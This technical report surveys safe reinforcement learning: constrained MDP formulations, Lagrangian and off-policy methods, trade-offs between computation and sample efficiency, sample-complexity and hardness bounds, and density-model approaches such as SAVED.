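# Trade-offs between computational cost and sample efficiency in safe reinforcement learning

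## Data, safety violations and computation in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earns more. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the program does, both after training and, ideally, during it. This is difficult because a program that has never had an accident has little information about how to avoid one. Researchers therefore try to get more learning out of each trial, often by adding a second learned component, such as a model of which situations are familiar or a model that can generate new ones. These components reduce the number of trials needed, and perhaps the number of accidents, but they require extra computation to train and often to run.

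### A robot, a goal and some obstacles

A small wheeled robot has to drive to a marked spot without entering any of several danger zones. At each step, the program that controls it, called the agent, reads the current state from the robot's sensors and chooses an action, such as how hard to turn and push forward. The environment, which may be real or simulated, then returns a new sensor reading, a reward and a safety cost. This exchange is one environment step, or sample. The reward is positive when the robot gets closer to the goal. The safety cost is 1 if the robot is inside a danger zone and 0 otherwise. In this report, "cost" on its own means the safety cost, "price" means money, and "computation" means machine time.

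The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. A second network, called a critic, helps with learning by predicting the total future reward if the agent takes a given action now and then follows its current policy. Safe agents often also have a cost critic, which predicts total safety cost in the same way. This prediction matters because harm comes later than the actions that cause it. For example, a robot speeding toward a danger zone has a cost of 0 until it crosses the edge, and by then it may be unable to brake.

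Algorithms also differ in whether they reuse old data. On-policy methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only from steps that the current policy has just taken. Off-policy methods, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes on-policy training as usually more stable and off-policy training as more data-efficient. Reusing data tends to take more computing time, because it involves more gradient updates per environment step (a higher updates-to-data, or UTD, ratio).

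### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function r and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost function c and a limit d. For a policy π, the expected totals of reward and of safety cost are

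J_r(π) = E(Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)) and J_c(π) = E(Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)).

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that shrinks the weight of the distant future. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the wanted level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to cut through the danger zones, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also doesn't account for safety while the robot is learning.

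The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but lets it move. It replaces the constrained problem with

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ sets how much reward one unit of safety cost cancels. Training alternates between two moves. The policy changes so as to raise this quantity for the present λ, and then λ itself changes:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c(π) − d)),

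with α a small step size. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per run. If the robot averages 60, λ rises by 35α and danger zones become less attractive. If it averages 10, λ falls by 15α and reward counts for more again. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) compares this to a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Instead of guessing the right fine, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

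The multiplier reacts late, though. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the oscillations common in this kind of training to that delay. The penalty stays too weak for a while, then overshoots, and the policy swings between violations and excessive caution. A Lagrangian agent that finishes training within its safety limit may therefore well have broken it many times along the way. *CSPO* (2026) addresses the overshoot by scaling each correction to how steeply the safety cost changes with the policy's weights.

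### Limits on the average and limits at every step

J_c(π) is an average over runs, so it doesn't show how violations are distributed among them. With a limit of 25, a robot that spends 25 steps in a danger zone on every run satisfies the constraint exactly, and so does one that completes nine runs cleanly and spends 250 steps there on the tenth. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) points out that even the optimal solution of a CMDP can include individual trajectories that violate the safety condition. Limiting the average is sensible for wear on a joint, but not for collisions with people.

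The alternative is a constraint that must hold at every step. Let h(s) be a function that is positive when state s is unsafe, for instance the depth of the robot's intrusion into a danger zone. The requirement becomes

h(s_t) ≤ 0 for every t.

Other formulations lie in between. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations and how they relate. A chance constraint, for example, caps the probability that a run contains any unsafe state. That probability is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps per run, so an average limit of 0.01 unsafe steps per run guarantees that at most one run in a hundred, on average, contains an unsafe step. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound on this probability, because no probability exceeds 1.

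Constraints that apply at every step are harder to train for. A continuous floor has infinitely many positions, each with its own condition, so a single multiplier is no longer enough. Zhang and colleagues use a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. They find that the ordinary update rule makes the network's outputs oscillate worse than a single multiplier does, because correcting the output for one state also changes the outputs for neighbouring states.

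In some states, a violation may also be unavoidable. A robot already skidding into an obstacle may have no action left that keeps h at or below zero, so the constraint can't guide its choice. Li and colleagues use a critic to estimate the worst violation still to come. Where some policy can keep that worst value at or below zero, the agent pursues reward; elsewhere it tries to minimize the worst violation. The constraint is hard only in the formulation, because the critic is learned from data and can be wrong. They therefore still have to measure the trained policy's safety by experiment.

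### Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and two baselines

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from simulations of robots like the one above. Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built, has three robots: a simple one called Point that turns and moves on a plane, a two-wheel-drive Car and a four-legged Doggo. They must reach goals, press buttons or push a box amid hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random at the start of every run, so the agent cannot memorise a route. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit in the original experiments was 25 unsafe steps per run.

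*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots and tasks, realistic camera input and problems with several agents. It also replaced a software interface that was no longer maintained after 2021. Scores from the two suites are not strictly comparable because *Safety-Gymnasium* adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots.

Two baselines, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, recur throughout this literature. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO. At each update, CPO searches only policies close to the current one and selects the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost stays within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with the moving multiplier described above.

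Ray and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks and scaled the results so that plain PPO, which ignores safety, scores 1. PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 0.24 and exceeded the cost limit by only 0.03. CPO earned 0.78 but exceeded the limit by 0.59, which they attributed to approximation errors. These results contradicted the original CPO paper by Achiam and colleagues. The exact figures deserve little weight because the experiments used three random seeds and hand-tuned settings.

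PPO-Lagrangian was cautious in later tests too. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested it on *CRAX*, a newer and much faster suite, where it stayed within the limit in 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty but had the highest reward of the safe methods in only two. On the Doggo tasks in Safety Gym, it kept the robot within the limit but had zero return.

### Three expenses

Training a safe reinforcement learning agent requires environment steps and computation, and can involve safety violations. Training-time safety concerns violations while the agent learns, and deployment safety concerns violations after it goes into service. Computation is needed both to train the policy and to choose each action after training.

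Training for fewer steps usually gives an agent fewer chances to act unsafely. Ray and colleagues trained the simulated robots Point and Car for 10 million steps. At ten steps a second, a physical robot would need more than eleven days of uninterrupted driving to match that. An agent that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000 would take 250,000 unsafe steps during training. Halving the number of training steps at the same rate would halve that total. Ray and colleagues also argue that methods which neither store old data nor learn a model of the environment must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

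But a method can learn quickly and still be unsafe. Tomilin and colleagues compared four algorithms by how early each reached good reward and how far each overshot the cost limit during training. P3O, which increases its penalty when violations occur, learned fastest on average, scoring 0.59 on a relative scale of learning speed, against 0.51 and 0.48 for two Lagrangian methods. It also overshot the limit furthest on all but one of the tasks where any of the four broke it. On a task in which a humanoid must stay under a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot during training was larger than the cost limit itself. It ended within the cost limit, so its final scores alone would have made it look safe.

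Computation can also differ between algorithms that use the same amount of data. SAC and PPO reached comparable results across four CRAX tasks after 500 million steps each, but on the one task Tomilin and colleagues timed, SAC took 41 minutes and PPO took 13. Because the comparison fixed the number of steps, it doesn't show how many fewer SAC could have used. The simulator affects computing time even more. Their full set of experiments took two weeks on a single graphics processor, and they estimate that the equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. When a simulator generates steps this quickly, there is little reason to use extra computation to reduce their number. There is good reason to do so on a physical robot, where each step takes real time and may end in a crash.

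The computation needed to choose each action can matter more than the computation needed for training. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) built an agent that simulates many candidate futures before every action and executes the first action of a promising safe one. Because this is too slow for some real-time uses, they also built a variant that simulates only during training and afterwards uses a policy network to choose each action directly.

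### Density models and generative models

A density model assigns each state or action a probability density, which is high where data are plentiful and low where they are sparse. For the robot, a stretch of floor it crosses daily gets a high value and an unvisited corner a low one. A kernel density estimate, one of the simplest density models, places a small bump on every stored point and averages the bumps: p(x) = (1/n) Σ K_h(x − x_i), where x_i are the n data points and h is the width of the bump. It needs almost no training, but each query compares x with every stored point, and the estimate gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. A normalizing flow is a neural network f that maps data to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, through reversible steps. Its density can be computed exactly as log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where p_z is the simple density and the last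 term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space. Flows take longer to train than kernel density estimates and can use only invertible layers.

A generative model learns from data to produce new samples, which may be states, actions or whole trajectories. Normalizing flows are also generative models, since running one backwards produces samples. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each data point into a short code and rebuild the point from it. It generates a sample by decoding a random code in a single pass, but gives only a lower bound on the log density. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted data, then generates a sample by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over many passes through the network. This is slow, but diffusion models work well when a choice has several distinct good answers. For example, if a robot can go round an obstacle on the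 left or the right, a policy that outputs a single Gaussian may average the two and drive straight at the obstacle. A world model is a generative model of the environment that takes a state and an action and produces a plausible next state, reward and cost.

In theoretical papers, "generative model" means a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a next state drawn from the true dynamics. "Queryable simulator" is a clearer name. An algorithm can use one to place a simulated robot at the edge of a danger zone at full speed and test braking a thousand times, without the real robot ever driving there. A physical robot can only continue from its current state. A learned world model also accepts any state and action, but its predictions are estimates, and they are likely to be least accurate in states the robot has seldom visited, which often include the dangerous ones. Bounds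 on the number of queries to a perfect simulator are therefore a poor guide to how much data a robot with a learned model will need.

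## Reusing data: how more computation reduces the samples needed

An agent can learn from fewer environment steps without any density or generative model, by training for longer on the steps it has already taken. Each record in an off-policy agent's replay buffer holds the state, the action, the reward, the safety cost and the next state. For one gradient update the agent draws a batch of records, often 256, and compares the critic's prediction Q(s, a) for each one with a target,

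r + γ Q̄(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action the current policy would choose there, and Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic. The difference between the prediction and the target is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and the update adjusts the critic's weights to reduce it. Because a′ comes from the current policy, the target for an old record changes when the policy changes, so the critic can still learn from that record.

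The UTD ratio, σ, is the number of such updates per environment step. With a batch of 256 and σ = 1, each record is sampled for updates 256 times on average over the run. At σ = 20, the average is 5,120 times.

### Two fitted laws

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured how much data this saves. They trained three off-policy algorithms on 12 simulated control tasks. SAC learned four tasks from OpenAI Gym, and BRO, a descendant of SAC with a larger network, learned seven from the DeepMind Control Suite. PQL, which its designers built for massively parallel simulation, learned one from Isaac Gym. For several values of σ, they searched for a good batch size and learning rate and recorded how many environment steps the agent needed to reach a target reward. The results fit the law

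D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α.

D is the number of environment steps needed, and D_min is the part that more reuse can't remove. The second term is the part that reuse can reduce; β sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as σ grows. The fitted α was 0.69 for OpenAI Gym, 0.74 for the DeepMind suite and 0.87 for Isaac Gym. When α is 0.74, doubling σ cuts the second term by about 40%.

The computation needed to reach the same reward is

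C(σ) ≈ 10 · N · B(σ) · σ · D(σ),

where N is the number of weights in the critic and B(σ) is the best batch size at that ratio. The product σ · D is the total number of updates. The 10 counts arithmetic operations per weight and record: a forward pass through the network takes about 2, a backward pass takes about 4, and each critic update needs three forward passes and one backward pass. The formula leaves out updates to the policy network, which happen once per environment step whatever the value of σ.

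In the fits for the two larger suites, raising σ from 1 to 8 cuts the data needed by 55% on OpenAI Gym but by only 28% on the DeepMind suite, where the agent is already fairly close to D_min at σ = 1. The number of updates rises 3.6-fold on OpenAI Gym and 5.8-fold on the DeepMind suite, but computation rises only about 1.8-fold and 2.2-fold because the best batch size falls as σ rises.

### A worked example

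As an illustration, suppose a task has D_min = 100,000 and α = 0.5, and the reducible part is 400,000 steps at σ = 1. Each time σ quadruples, the reducible part halves. The last column assumes the batch size shrinks in proportion to σ^−0.47, the rate Rybkin and colleagues fitted on the DeepMind suite.

| σ | Environment steps | Updates | Computation, fixed batch | Computation, shrinking batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
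| 1 | 500,000 | 0.5 million | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 300,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 200,000 | 3.2 million | 6.4 | 1.7 |

The benefit of extra updates falls quickly as σ increases. Raising σ from 1 to 4 takes 3.5 additional updates for every environment step saved, and raising it from 4 to 16 takes 20. Beyond σ = 16, even an unlimited number of updates could save only another 100,000 steps.

A physical robot that takes ten steps a second would finish more than eight hours sooner at σ = 16 than at σ = 1, if the updates kept pace with it. If the robot had to wait for the extra 2.7 million updates and each took 11 milliseconds, the wait would use up those hours. Using a smaller batch wouldn't save much time, because a graphics processor handles the records in a batch in parallel, while the updates have to run one after another.

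If the robot spent 25 of every 1,000 steps in a danger zone in both runs, the shorter run would also reduce its unsafe steps from 12,500 to 5,000. But heavier reuse could change that rate. The fitted laws don't cover violations, because Rybkin and colleagues fitted them to reward alone, on tasks without safety constraints.

Their measure of progress would also need to change. They smooth each learning curve so that it never falls, then record when it first reaches the target. Doing this with safety cost would hide the swings between violation and excessive caution that Lagrangian training tends to produce. A law for safe learning would have to use the point after which the agent stays within its limit.

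### Overfitting, batch size and network size

Raising σ without changing other settings often makes an agent worse. One reason is overfitting, where the critic's error becomes small on the records it trains on but not on the newest steps, which come from a policy that has changed since those records were collected. Another is loss of plasticity, where a network becomes less able to fit new targets after many updates. Rybkin and colleagues found that smaller batches counteract overfitting and lower learning rates counteract loss of plasticity. On OpenAI Gym, agents that reused settings tuned at σ = 2 for other values of σ needed more data than agents with settings adjusted to each value, and the gap widened as σ rose.

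Extra computation can also pay for a larger critic. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varied network size together with σ and extended the data law to

D(σ, N) ≈ D_min + (a/σ)^p + (b/N)^q,

where a, b, p and q are fitted constants. They used BRO and a similar algorithm, SimbaV2, with networks from 256 to 4,096 units wide and batches from 4 to 4,096 records.

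The best batch size depends on the size of the network. With a small critic, a larger batch lowers the TD error on the training records but can raise it on records held back for testing. Large critics tolerate much larger batches. At σ = 8, the best batch size for the largest network was about 40 times that for the smallest.

Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting and trace it to the targets, which the critic itself produces. A small network can't keep its predictions for different situations separate, so fitting some records well shifts the targets for others. To test this, they trained a second critic to match the first one's targets without influencing them. Even a wide second critic did poorly on held-back records when a narrow network produced the targets, but a narrower one could match a wide network's targets quite well.

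How an agent divides its computation between updates and network size therefore affects how much data it needs. On the four tasks where Fu and colleagues compared strategies with equal computation, raising only σ took 26% more data on average than the best combination of the two, and enlarging only the network took 11% more. They suggest starting with a larger network and a mild increase in σ. This also saves time, because a graphics processor can do most of a larger network's extra work in parallel. A larger critic doesn't slow the robot down after training, because only the policy network chooses actions.

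These experiments also had no safety constraints, so it is unknown whether cost critics overfit in the same way. There is reason to suspect they do, because safe reinforcement learning experiments commonly use critics only 256 units wide, the smallest size Fu and colleagues tested.

### Underestimated safety cost

When a safe agent reuses data, it has the additional problem that its cost critic tends to underestimate harm. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this happens even when the critic's errors average zero. Suppose four actions each have a true total safety cost of 20, and the critic's estimates are 16, 19, 21 and 24. A policy that tries to reduce safety cost picks the first action, for which the estimate is 4 too low. That estimate then enters the targets for earlier states, so the error spreads. Off-policy learning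 makes the underestimation worse, because the stored data come from older policies and the critic's errors are larger to begin with.

An error of the same size does less damage in a reward critic. The policy can improve its reward as long as the critic ranks actions correctly, even if all the predicted values are wrong. But the Lagrangian multiplier λ depends on the predicted value itself, because its update compares the predicted safety cost with the limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 27 and the critic predicts 23, λ falls when it should rise.

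Wu and colleagues confirmed the bias in SAC-Lagrangian, which combines SAC with a multiplier that changes during training. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its safety cost with the critic's prediction. On both tasks they examined, the critic greatly underestimated this cost and the agent exceeded its limit.

Their own method, called CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), trains several cost critics from different starting weights: four on locomotion tasks and six on Safety Gym tasks. It replaces the single estimate with

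Q_UCB = mean + k × standard deviation,

taken over the critics, with k usually 0.5. Disagreement among the critics is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, so the estimate rises where data are scarce. If four critics predict 20, 22, 24 and 30, the mean is 24, but Q_UCB is 25.9, and an agent with a limit of 25 becomes more careful.

CAL also changes the penalty. In place of λ, the policy update uses

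max(0, λ − κ(d − Q_UCB)),

where d is the limit and κ is a constant, 10 on most tasks. When predicted safety cost exceeds the limit by 1, the penalty weight immediately rises by 10, without waiting for λ to catch up. It falls just as promptly once the policy is back inside the limit. Wu and colleagues found that this reduced oscillation. The steadier policy then collects data from a narrower set of situations, the critics come to agree there, and the safety margin shrinks.

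Both changes matter because CAL runs at a high UTD ratio, which is 20 on most tasks, 10 on Humanoid and 40 on HalfCheetah. With six cost critics and two reward critics, a ratio of 20 means 160 critic updates for every environment step. CAL earned about as much reward as the best on-policy methods in far fewer steps. None of those methods met the safety limit on every task, even after 5 million steps.

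Wu and colleagues trained CAL and three other off-policy safe methods on two tasks, using 1, 10 and 20 updates per environment step. More updates improved the other methods' rewards but not their compliance with the safety limit. Setting k to 0 in CAL, which removes its allowance for disagreement between safety estimates, sharply increased violations, and on two Safety Gym tasks the agent never learned to stay within the limit. The additional updates therefore made learning faster, but safety depended on correcting the safety estimate.

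Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a live advertising platform, where an automated bidder had to give each advertiser a minimum return on its spending. The platform allowed one policy update a week, after collecting 51.2 million records, so CAL had to learn as much as possible from stored data. By the fourth week, 17.3% of outcomes under CAL violated the requirement, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% under four other methods, which made CAL the safest of the five but still far from reliable.

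### Rare costs and unsafe exploration

A high UTD ratio may work less well when safety costs are rare. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, used a cost of 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. They found that a high ratio quickly made CAL too cautious to earn much reward, so they ran it at σ = 1. They attribute its earlier success at σ = 20 to denser signals, such as a cost equal to the robot's speed at every step. Signal density can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also used σ = 20 on Safety Gym tasks with sparse costs. The two groups used different settings, and neither tested a range of ratios across a range of cost densities.

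Both found that cost critics handle rare events poorly. In Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, the critics underestimated safety cost early in training, and the agents exceeded their safety limits then. An agent that has rarely hit anything has few records of collisions, and replaying those records more often doesn't add new ones.

Off-policy agents also have more freedom in how they collect data. An on-policy agent collects data with the policy it is training, so any safety limit on that policy also limits its exploration. An off-policy agent can explore with a different policy, which may take more risks. Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, explores actions that might earn more reward, but stays closer to the current policy when the predicted safety cost would exceed the limit. Because this protection depends on the cost critic's predictions, it is weakest early in training, when the critic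 is least accurate.

The table compares COX-Q with four other methods in a driving simulator. Each agent trained for 512,000 steps in each of three traffic scenarios, and the table gives totals across all three. Unsafe events are collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | Type | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | On-policy | 14,179 | 709 |
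| SAC-Lagrangian | Off-policy | 5,290 | 282 |
| CAL | Off-policy | 3,958 | 245 |
| ORAC | Off-policy, exploration without a cost limit | 10,641 | 143 |
| COX-Q | Off-policy, exploration with a cost limit | 4,582 | 132 |

CPPOPID, a version of PPO with a faster-reacting multiplier, had more than three times as many unsafe events as CAL in the same number of steps. On-policy methods usually train for millions of steps, so CPPOPID had probably not learned much yet. If it were trained on a real road, though, those early mistakes would still be dangerous.

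ORAC had relatively few collisions in testing, partly because 985 of its runs ran out of time before reaching the destination. Its exploration also caused more than twice as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q's. COX-Q had 16% more unsafe events than CAL in training, but 46% fewer collisions in testing. Which of these two methods is preferable depends on where training takes place, since unsafe events during training hardly matter in a simulator. The experiment used a single random seed, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

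### Training time on industrial problems

Reusing data doesn't always lead to a better policy, even with more machine time. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight safe algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling a chemical plant, running power stations and managing stock. They trained every algorithm on the same type of machine, with one Nvidia T4 graphics processor, and recorded how many hours each run took.

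They report that DDPG-Lagrangian, an off-policy method, took roughly twice as long as the on-policy methods. In their detailed timings, it took between 2 and 3.6 times as long in ten of eleven environments as TRPO-Lagrangian, an on-policy method that limits how far each update can move the policy. On an air-separation plant, for example, DDPG-Lagrangian took 8.8 hours and TRPO-Lagrangian took 2.4. In the remaining environment, a power grid with network constraints, DDPG-Lagrangian was slightly faster.

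These times cover whole training runs, so they don't show how long each method needs to reach a given standard. An off-policy method that took twice as long per run could still reach that standard sooner if it needed a quarter of the steps, but the final results make this unlikely here. Across the eight environments in the main comparison, TRPO-Lagrangian met the safety limit in five and CPO in four. DDPG-Lagrangian and one version of SAC each met it in one, and another version of SAC met it in two.

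Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that estimates learned from old data fit the current policy poorly. Such estimates are especially unreliable in their scheduling problems, because a small change in an action can switch a machine on or off and make a feasible schedule infeasible. None of the off-policy methods they tested used CAL's correction for underestimated safety cost, so the results are evidence against plain Lagrangian methods with replay, and CAL might do better.

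### Varying the number of samples per update

On-policy methods can also save data by varying how much they collect before each update. Most collect a fixed amount, but Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, argue that this wastes samples when the right direction for the update is obvious and provides too few when it isn't. Their algorithm, ESPO, sets the amount by comparing the gradient for changing the policy's weights to raise reward with the one for lowering safety cost.

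ESPO follows only the safety gradient when the safety cost is well above the limit, and only the reward gradient when the cost is well below it. In a band around the limit, it uses both. If the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, a step along either one harms the other's objective, so ESPO removes the conflicting part of each and collects more samples than usual for the next update. In all other cases, it collects fewer than usual.

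On three tasks, ESPO used 5.1 to 6.2 million environment steps, while two comparable methods used 8 million. On two other tasks, it used 7.3 and 7.6 million steps, while three Lagrangian-type methods used 10 million. ESPO earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and was safer than most of them. The step counts are totals for complete training runs, so they don't show how many steps each method needed to reach the same reward.

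Part of ESPO's advantage comes from oscillating less between reward and safety. In one comparison, 99.4% of ESPO's updates were at least partly aimed at improving reward, compared with 35.6% for CRPO, an older method that switches abruptly between the two goals. Most of CRPO's updates went to repairing safety violations that its own reward updates had caused.

Raising the UTD ratio reduces the samples needed but takes more computation. ESPO reduced both, and Gu and colleagues report training times 21% to 38% shorter. They warn that time won't always fall in proportion to samples, because it also depends on the task and on how much of the simulation runs in parallel. ESPO still discards its data after use and needs millions of steps, so although its savings are useful in a simulator, they wouldn't make it practical to train a physical robot from scratch.

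### How much data a safety constraint requires

D_min in the fitted law is specific to particular algorithms and tasks, and a better algorithm might lower it. Theory can give limits that apply to every algorithm, but only for simplified problems. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) studied CMDPs with a finite number of states S and actions A, and a simulator the learner can query. They asked how many queries the learner needs to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

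The answer depends on how strictly the policy must meet its limit. If it may exceed the limit by up to ε, the number of queries is about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the same as for a problem with no safety constraint at all. If the final policy must satisfy the limit exactly, the number becomes

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²).

Here ζ, the Slater constant, is how far the safest possible policy's expected safety cost falls below the limit. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the increase in samples.

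Strictness takes more data because estimates contain errors. A learner that aims exactly at the limit will sometimes land just above it, so it has to aim at a tighter one, lower by some margin Δ. The margin reduces reward. One way to create it is to use the safest policy on a fraction w of runs. This lowers expected safety cost by wζ, so w must be Δ/ζ. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the loss of reward is at most Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)). To keep that loss below ε, the margin can be no larger than

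Δ = ε ζ (1 − γ),

and the learner must estimate safety cost to about that accuracy. Putting Δ in place of ε in the first formula gives the second.

For example, let γ = 0.99, ε = 5 and ζ = 10. A learner that may exceed the limit slightly needs estimates accurate to about 5. A learner that must comply strictly needs them accurate to 0.5, which takes 100 times as many queries. If the safest policy were only 1 below the limit (ζ = 1), strict compliance would take 10,000 times as many queries as when slight violations are allowed. The designer can sometimes increase ζ by loosening the limit or giving the robot better brakes.

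In this result, "strict" means only that the final policy's average safety cost is within the limit, with high probability. The bound doesn't restrict what happens during learning, since queries to a simulator harm nobody. For a robot with continuous sensor readings, S is infinite, so the formulas can't predict how many steps it will need. But a policy close to its limit should still need more data, because its safety cost has to be estimated accurately.

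### Problems that need little data but a lot of computation

When a CMDP has a modest number of states, linear programming can solve it efficiently once the learner has estimated the transition probabilities. In large problems, the learner also has to generalise from the states it has seen to the ones it hasn't. In some of these problems, a small amount of data contains enough information to identify a good policy, but no fast algorithm can find that policy from the data.

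Kane, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a setting where the learner knows a list of features for every state and action, and the best achievable future reward is a weighted sum of those features. The learner only has to find the weights. Earlier work had shown that the number of samples needed is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the length of a run, however many states there are. Kane and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless NP = RP.

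NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP contains problems that a computer can solve quickly using random choices. Most computer scientists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle into a reinforcement learning problem. The puzzle is to find values for a set of true-or-false variables that satisfy a formula, given that at most one solution exists. Roughly, each state is a trial assignment, each action changes one variable, and the agent earns a substantial reward only by finding the solution. A computer can simulate this environment without knowing the solution, so a fast learning algorithm could be used to solve the puzzle quickly, and therefore every problem in NP.

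This result rules out polynomial time but doesn't show how much longer learning must take. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves a much stronger lower bound on learning time, exponential in the number of features and the length of a run. The proof relies on a stronger assumption, the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices.

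That assumption is now known to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which makes the same claim about algorithms that make no random choices. The proof was machine-checked, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The randomized version is also false, because algorithms that make no random choices are a special case of randomized algorithms. The exponential bound is therefore no longer supported, and neither is a weaker bound in the 2022 paper that used the same assumption. That paper's main result still stands, because it needs only NP ≠ RP.

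A faster algorithm for 3-SAT could remove the exponential bound on these learning problems, but it wouldn't itself be an algorithm for reinforcement learning. The problems still couldn't be solved in polynomial time unless NP = RP. The time required could grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

The surviving result also applies to safe reinforcement learning, since a CMDP with a limit too high to restrict the learner is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It concerns the worst case, and a practical task such as moving a robot across a room is unlikely to resemble a logic puzzle encoded as a reinforcement learning problem. But it rules out a general guarantee that a learner can make up for scarce data with a reasonable amount of extra computation. Rybkin and colleagues measured the smooth trade-off between data and computation on 12 tasks, so a designer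 with a new task has to measure it again.

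## Density models that mark familiar and safe states

A cost critic learns about danger from unsafe steps, so it is least accurate when the agent has had few accidents. A density model can learn instead from the states the agent has already passed through without harm. The designer fits the model to those states and keeps the agent where the density is high, so the agent doesn't have to enter a dangerous region to learn to avoid it. But the agent has to evaluate the density every time it considers a move, and a short record of safe states leaves it little room to explore.

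### Planning back to states that led to success

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, applied this idea to robots that repeat one task from nearly the same starting point. Their method, SAVED, starts from demonstrations, usually 20 to 100 of them, which may be slow but must be safe. It then works as follows:

1. Store every state from every run that reached the goal, including the demonstrations.
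2. Fit a kernel density estimate to the stored states.
3. Before each action, sample many sequences of H actions and simulate each one several times with a learned model of the robot's dynamics.
4. Discard a sequence if any of its simulations ends in a state with zero density, or if too many of them break a constraint, for example by hitting an obstacle.
5. Execute the first action of the best remaining sequence, then plan again.
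6. After the run, retrain the dynamics model, and add the run's states to the store if it reached the goal.

The robot can try a shortcut through unfamiliar states as long as the plan ends at a state from which it has finished the task before. If the shortcut works, the robot adds its states to the store and can go further next time.

The kernel is the bump that the estimate places on each stored state, and α is its width. A Gaussian kernel gives some density to every point in space, so the designer has to choose a cut-off. A top-hat kernel is constant up to distance α and zero beyond it. The density is then positive exactly when the nearest stored state is within α, so a standard nearest-neighbour search can check it. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the top-hat kernel mainly because this check is fast. They also had some success with Gaussian kernels, but these took significantly more computation.

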